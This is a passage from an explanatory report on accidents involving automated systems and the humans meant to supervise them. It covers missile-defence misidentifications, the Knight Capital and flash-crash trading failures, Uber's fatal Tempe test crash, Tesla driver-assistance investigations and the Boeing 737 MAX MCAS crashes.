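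For 2003, Ding points to the known problems with classification and IFF. On this view, better crews would not have helped much, because they had neither the time nor the information to overrule the computer. Earlier feedback from operators might have led to software that crews could adjust to the missiles they expected to face. This explains well why the classification criteria were broad enough to include the Tornado, but it is a much weaker explanation for the communications equipment that was still in transit, the missing Mode 1 codes or the Tornado's route home.

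Ding's theory also needs evidence that a different process makes systems safer. The main example is flight-planning software that the US Air Force used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked closely with users from the start, and when the program struggled with the number of flights, they fixed it within 12 hours. But as Ding acknowledges, this was a single 17-day operation, and a failure would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch.

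The two explanations partly overlap. Much of Ding's evidence on Patriot comes from Hawley, who also criticises the waterfall process. Ding and Hawley disagree mainly about how much a better crew could have achieved with the same system. The later software test doesn't settle this, because the crews' training had gone badly and the system was still losing or mismatching tracks. Ding also concedes that the ghost track behind the F/A-18 shootdown was hard to foresee, which fits the theory that complex, fast systems will have some accidents whatever people do.

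### When people misread accurate data

Keeping a person in charge does not rule out this kind of disaster. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a highly automated system for tracking and engaging targets, and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis correctly showed it climbing, but the crew told their captain it was descending towards them. He decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

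Aegis supplied accurate data in a form that was hard to use. Its display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. An engineer on the project had argued in the 1970s for displaying this rate, without success. One reconstruction suggests that Aegis changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew, and that the old number then belonged to a navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending.

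The captain also had reason to fear waiting. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after the Stark's captain decided not to engage it. The navy had since given commanders more freedom to fire first.

A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, received the same radar data over a data link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. So people could judge the threat correctly from this data, at least aboard a ship that was not in the middle of the fight. The case also gives no reason to think a fully automatic system would have spared the airliner, because Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another.

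Iranian forces made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020, when they shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and killed 176 people. Iranian officials, as cited by Bode and Watts, said commanders had repeatedly warned the missile crew to expect cruise missiles. They said the operator tried to ask for permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Nobody outside Iran knows for certain whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer should not have confused them.

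## Automated trading, 2010 and 2012: failure faster than people can react

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute at most to overrule the computer. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times in ten seconds, so much of the harm may be done before anyone understands what is happening. In 2012, one US firm's software traded by mistake for 45 minutes and nearly ruined the firm. In 2010, programs belonging to many firms, most of them apparently working as designed, drove share prices down and back up within about half an hour.

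### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker in New Jersey that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split orders from the rest of Knight's system into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An order to buy 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100 each. SMARS had to stop once it had bought the 1,000.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the failure. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces it back nine years.

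1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped it when an order was complete.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. Nothing would now stop the function if something started it.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.
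4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last. Knight had no written rule that a second person should check, and nobody did.
5. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS sent out millions of orders to fill 212 customer orders, resulting in more than 4 million trades of 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions and was left close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s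 massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. Their monitoring tool did not display that limit, raised no alarm, could not block orders, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. They could have disconnected SMARS, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that, and its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading.

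At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a natural first response to a software failure, but here it made things worse because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. At a constant rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, saving $409 million. The real saving might have been greater, because the failed repair probably made the losses faster in the later minutes.

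An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million per second of the failure. At that rate, the account would have exceeded its $2 million limit in less than a second.

### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It trades electronically in Chicago, and share prices tend to follow it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, after bad news from Europe had unsettled the markets, the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23.

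The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint staff report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

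The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, and arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares. This spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At that moment, the exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds, as it does when a chain of automatic orders threatens to push the price outside a set range. Trading resumed at a slightly higher price. The E-mini then rose more than 40 points in three minutes, according to a letter from CME Group, the exchange's owner.

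Many individual shares were still falling. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. At one point Apple traded for almost $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

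### How sensible rules combine badly

A collapse like this can happen without a faulty program. The fund's program sold more when the market was busier, which is reasonable if a busy market has more buyers. But suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute and the program sells 900. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800 in the next minute, although there are no new long-term buyers. During the flash crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

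The fast traders avoided large holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Just before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further. In the stock market, many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price drops to a chosen level, so each fall set off more sales.

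Each of these rules makes sense for the person or firm using it, but together they formed a loop with almost no time to intervene between steps. This lack of time between steps is called tight coupling.

Computer simulations suggest that trading speed affects market stability. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) modelled a market with fast and slow traders, and counted a flash crash whenever the price dropped at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. Crashes occurred when both kinds of trader were present but not when all of them were slow. *Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability* (2020) found that automated market makers could make prices oscillate through delays and feedback, without anyone intending it. These models show that such effects are possible, but their results depend on assumptions about how traders behave.

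Slower markets can crash in this way too. *Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (2019) points out that US shares had a similarly severe crash on 28 May 1962, long before electronic trading. Automation probably did not create the feedback, but it left people much less time to interrupt it.

### The dispute over the cause

CME objected to the official account the day after it came out. CME Group (2010) said the fund's sale was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising. The last point fits the official report, in which the program had sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

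CME was defending its own market and a customer, and its percentages are less reassuring than they sound because volume counts a contract again every time it changes hands. The 35,000 contracts sold on the way down were almost six times the most that the fast traders and market makers were ever willing to hold together.

In a 2014 revision of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders, whom many people blamed, did not cause the crash but did make it worse. Fast traders often buy the last contracts available at the current price just before it rises, or sell to the last buyers just before it falls. On a calm day, this trading only makes price changes happen a few milliseconds sooner, but when the price is already dropping steeply, it adds to the fall.

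The version published in 2017 makes a narrower claim, that the fast traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change significantly as prices fell. They seem not to have panicked, but watching them on the three previous days would have given little hint of a problem, since the same behaviour had been harmless then. The official report drew on an early version of this research, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

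In 2015, the US government accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders to mislead other traders, with no intention of filling them. According to Fortune (2016), Sarao used an automated program to place about $200 million of sell orders, changed them thousands of times and then cancelled them. He later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million in penalties, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The criminal case ended with a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his help in catching other cheats.

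In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the E-mini's order records to the millisecond and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the collapse. His orders were far from the current price, and the imbalances such orders create had almost no relationship with later price movements. A large sale in an already unsettled market fit the data better. But they did not have access to the trading programs, so they could not rule out that some of them reacted to such distant orders.

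*The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests that the fund may have been able to sell only to buyers in Chicago because the arbitrageurs who normally connect the E-mini to other markets had stopped doing so. Even so, Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the cause is still not understood. Several of these explanations could be true together, though the large sale has more support as a cause than Sarao's orders. It is harder to say whether the sale would have caused a crash on a calmer day.

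### Limits, switches and pauses

Regulators and firms have relied mainly on three remedies. Pre-trade limits reject an order before it reaches the market if it is too large, looks like a duplicate or would take the firm past a financial limit. Kill switches stop a program or a whole firm from trading. Circuit breakers halt trading for everyone when a price moves too far.

The SEC adopted a rule requiring pre-trade limits in November 2010, and it was in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could send mistaken orders. The SEC fined Knight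 $12 million over the 2012 failure, in the first case it brought under the rule.

The Knight incident provides little evidence about how well pre-trade limits work, because SMARS lacked the ones it needed. The strong case for them rests mostly on arithmetic like the calculation above. Elsewhere, Knight had a form of kill switch that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. A manual switch on SMARS would have helped less, because someone would first have had to recognise that it was needed.

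After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges began testing circuit breakers for individual shares. If the price of any S&P 500 share moved 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. Accenture's plunge would have triggered a pause, but a share that fell only as far as the E-mini did would have kept trading.

The best evidence that trading pauses work is that the E-mini recovered immediately after one, while some shares were still collapsing. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses partly for this reason. But this was a single event, and the recovery may have another explanation. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late at about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled late, and prices began to recover almost immediately.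 Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and say the pause may have been necessary for the data to improve.

Sudden price swings still happened after the new safeguards were introduced. Kirilenko and colleagues mention one in US government bonds on 15 October 2014. The safeguards may still be useful, since nobody knows how many other swings they prevented or how bad this one would have been without them.

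The fastest remedies are all automatic. The exchange's system paused the E-mini at 2:45:28 without a human decision, and five seconds would have been too short for a person to work out what was wrong. People had exercised control earlier, when they chose the price range and the length of the pause. It also helped that a market has a reasonably safe state, since closing one for five seconds does little harm.

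But automatic safeguards can have gaps. SMARS had one that blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not apply to orders for the day's first auction that Knight received before the market opened. All 212 orders that set off the failure were of that kind.

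## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a person asked to watch

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The woman Uber paid to sit in the driver's seat and watch the road was looking down when Herzberg crossed. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough, whereas a trading program can do its damage before anyone understands what is happening.

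### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

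To predict where an object would go, the software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then combined the object's past positions with a typical goal for that class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary, and its predictions did not account for pedestrians crossing where there was no crosswalk.

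| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
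| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors worked throughout. Plotting Herzberg's positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, even to someone who didn't know what the sensors had detected.

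Uber had added the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no hazard. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted her when it began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

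That second probably mattered a great deal. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. When the software detected the emergency, the car was roughly 73 feet from the point of impact. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

### How the operator became the only safeguard

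The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber had them switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the braking system could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a reputation to protect, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a similar test on a closed track, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber resolved the conflict after the crash by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

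Uber had also removed a person from the car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while a second took notes on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A colleague in the next seat would probably have kept the Tempe operator from streaming a television show for 40 minutes.

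Every test car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, fired nine and retrained the rest. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, so others may well have gone uncaught. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the previous quarter.

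Each of these choices had a reason, and each was less risky if the operator was paying attention. But Uber relied on the same person to compensate for the risks of all of them.

### The operator and the prosecutors

The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Before this trip she put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, a minute after the crash. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap earlier on the stretch of road where the crash happened. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

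She told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system, not looking at a phone, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). But the tablet recorded no interaction at that time and showed nothing that needed her input.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. The board does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

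The safety operator had effective control, since she could see the road and had working brakes and enough time to use them, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But she had no say in the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the empty passenger seat, and no one who did was charged.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of job 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants where operators supervised automatic controls. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. One of those tasks is watching for rare failures, which people do very badly.

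Bainbridge cites research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

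A more reliable machine can make this worse. The NTSB cites experiments in which people were worse at detecting failures when the system rarely failed. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) uses the term "lumberjack analogy" for the way more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at noticing and responding to failures.

Bainbridge's other main irony is that operators who only watch lose the skills they need to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. They also lack an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing, which plant operators used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to people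 who supervise AI agents, and adds that beginners may never acquire the skills.

The Tempe crash is good evidence that attention slackens during long monitoring, but it is weak evidence about lost skill, since the board ruled out inexperience as a factor. One could also object that Mackworth's volunteers were trying to pay attention, whereas the operator chose to stream a show. The board nevertheless regards her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means watching a system too little because it seldom fails. This differs from the automation bias of the Patriot crews, who believed a wrong output. After 73 trips, the operator's attention would probably have slackened even without a phone.

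Even people who respond to an alert need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people use automated driving in a simulator and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading a magazine. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but not fast enough for the alert in Tempe, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier on the same trip, the operator had taken three seconds to respond when the system signaled that it was disengaging.

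Bainbridge thought failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. By that standard, Uber should have made emergency braking work before testing at 45 mph.

### Ordinary drivers in the same role

Many Tesla owners now do a version of the Tempe operator's job, without her three weeks of training. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must supervise constantly and be ready to take over. (Cars with nobody at the wheel raise different problems.)

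US regulators have gradually changed their view of who is at fault when this supervision fails. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, closed its investigation without identifying a pattern of defects. When NHTSA widened a later investigation in 2022, it asked whether Autopilot itself was undermining the driver's supervision.

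In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot after concluding that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). NHTSA then closed its investigation, having found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

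The agency had examined 956 crashes and sorted 467 by type. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* says that in 78 crashes the drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer in time. These figures show that the kind of lapse seen in Tempe is common among ordinary drivers. Because they don't account for distance driven, they are not evidence that Teslas crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

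Attention has since moved to Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas*.

A separate NHTSA investigation covers about 3.2 million Tesla cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras. By July 2026 it had reached the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Kuai Keji's *NHTSA presses Tesla to hand over "Radar Saves Us" file* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek. NHTSA is also asking about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the warning for degraded system performance from red to yellow and removed its sound.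 This seems a strange change, because the driver may have stopped watching when the warning appears.

Some suspicions about the software have not held up. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This is weak evidence that Uber worried too much about false alarms, though its prototype may have braked more violently. In June, a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) later reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

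Tesla's driver assistance was involved in a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*) found further deaths in federal records. The count may be rising only because people are using the systems more, and, as the Katy crash shows, the software can be on during a crash without causing it. Outsiders can't easily check because the public records are redacted.

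### Watching the watcher

One reply to Bainbridge is that a machine can also monitor the person and sound an alarm when their attention drifts, but how well this works depends on what the machine measures. Early Teslas checked for pressure on the steering wheel, and drivers could defeat the check by wedging an orange into the wheel, according to InsideEVs. Tesla also introduced a "strike out" rule that disables Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignores its warnings. The 2023 recall was supposed to strengthen these controls, but NHTSA later opened a new inquiry into whether the changes worked, IoT World Today reported.

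The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, published a study of Autopilot's warnings in 2024. Fourteen people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings. They soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated but did not become more attentive between them, so they had mostly learned how to meet the system's requirements.

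Cameras that track the driver's eyes are harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, although a person can look at the road while thinking about something else. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a camera system that chimed and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also put a second person back in the car and lowered its top testing speed to 25 mph.

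A chime alone might not have saved Herzberg. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake at full force about two seconds before the impact. If the chime had sounded three seconds into her last glance down, she would have had about one second to look up, understand what she saw and hit the brake. The reports to a supervisor might have helped more. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down for at least three seconds seven times, and on the previous lap she had looked down for almost half a minute.

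## Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX and machines that were right when people were wrong

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who was not watching the road, the pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 were paying full attention and struggled against the automation until the end. Software pushed down the noses of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in response to false readings, and the crashes killed 346 people. But people have also died in the air because a crew trusted a person over a machine, and a different machine has saved unconscious pilots.

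### What MCAS was for

In 2011, Airbus had a new fuel-efficient airliner, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a rival from scratch, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In one steep test turn, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled back, although US rules require a smooth response.

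Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without any action by the pilots.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. At first, MCAS acted only at high speed, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

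Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight. These sensors stick out into the airflow, where birds and airport equipment sometimes damage them. If the one in use read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong. The pilots could trim the nose back up, but MCAS pushed it down again while the false reading continued. The design set no limit on how many times this could happen.

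Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker, the KC-46. It used at least two sensors, had less power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS kept undoing the pilot's trim, another asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once. Those at a meeting a week later concluded that no redesign was necessary.

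### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew survived. Mechanics had just fitted a replacement sensor, which was misaligned. According to FlightGlobal, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off, and then the nose repeatedly dropped. The crew worked through several checklists, including the one for a runaway stabiliser, in which the trim motor runs by itself. They turned off the electric trim with two cut-out switches, which stopped MCAS, and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesian investigators called the decision to continue "highly unusual".

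The next crew took off on 29 October 2018 without knowing any of this. The captain's sensor showed an angle more than 20 degrees higher than the copilot's, and only the captain's stick shaker was running, according to flight data described by Fortune (2018). The trim moved more than 30 times as MCAS lowered the nose and the pilots raised it again. They did not use the cut-out switches. After 13 minutes the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Euronews (2019) reported that the investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance.

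On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of the Ethiopian aircraft failed ten seconds after the nose lifted off the runway. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the stick shaker then started, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and the crew left the engines at take-off thrust. Opposing MCAS with the control column or the electric trim became harder and finally impossible. The crew cut off the electric trim but could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the trim back on, and MCAS acted once more. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

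Pulling on the column was not enough because it moves only the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. A badly tilted stabiliser can overpower them. An international panel of regulators, quoted by the House Transportation Committee, thought a closer review of MCAS before certification would probably have revealed this danger.

Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB objected that a bird had probably knocked the vane off the sensor, and that Boeing had sent every airline flying the MAX information about MCAS four months earlier. It also wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. Both countries had a stake in the finding, since Boeing is American and Ethiopia owned the airline. Both accounts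 may be partly right. Better flying might have saved Flight 302, but survival should not depend on exceptional flying after a bird strikes one sensor. The NTSB itself wrote in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

### Four seconds

A single sensor was acceptable on paper because Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup. It assumed they would recognise a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser and deal with it within four seconds. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed this assumption, but the panel of regulators found no studies to support the guidance.

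A failed sensor also looks different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. It sets off the stick shaker and corrupts the airspeed and altitude displays, so the pilots face several alarms that seem unrelated. The NTSB found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to these alarms together.

Boeing had some evidence on reaction times from a 2012 simulator session. One of its test pilots, with help from a colleague, dealt with a runaway in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this in at least six internal documents, but told the committee it could find no record of informing the FAA.

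Airline pilots were in a worse position than the test pilots because their manuals did not mention MCAS. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact", and they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS. It may have told them that the system existed, but several reviews found that the FAA received the details in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other.

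The pilots therefore had the means to stop MCAS but lacked the information to do so quickly. Bainbridge had predicted that people who supervise machines would lose manual skill. Such a loss may have made things worse, but more practice would not have taught the pilots about a function missing from their manuals.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the runaway stabiliser procedure, but the order did not mention MCAS. In a risk estimate completed on 3 December 2018, FAA staff expected that without a fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

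The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, expected by July 2019. According to Aerospace America, FAA administrator Steve Dickson later defended this decision, saying the agency had thought its order to pilots was sufficient.

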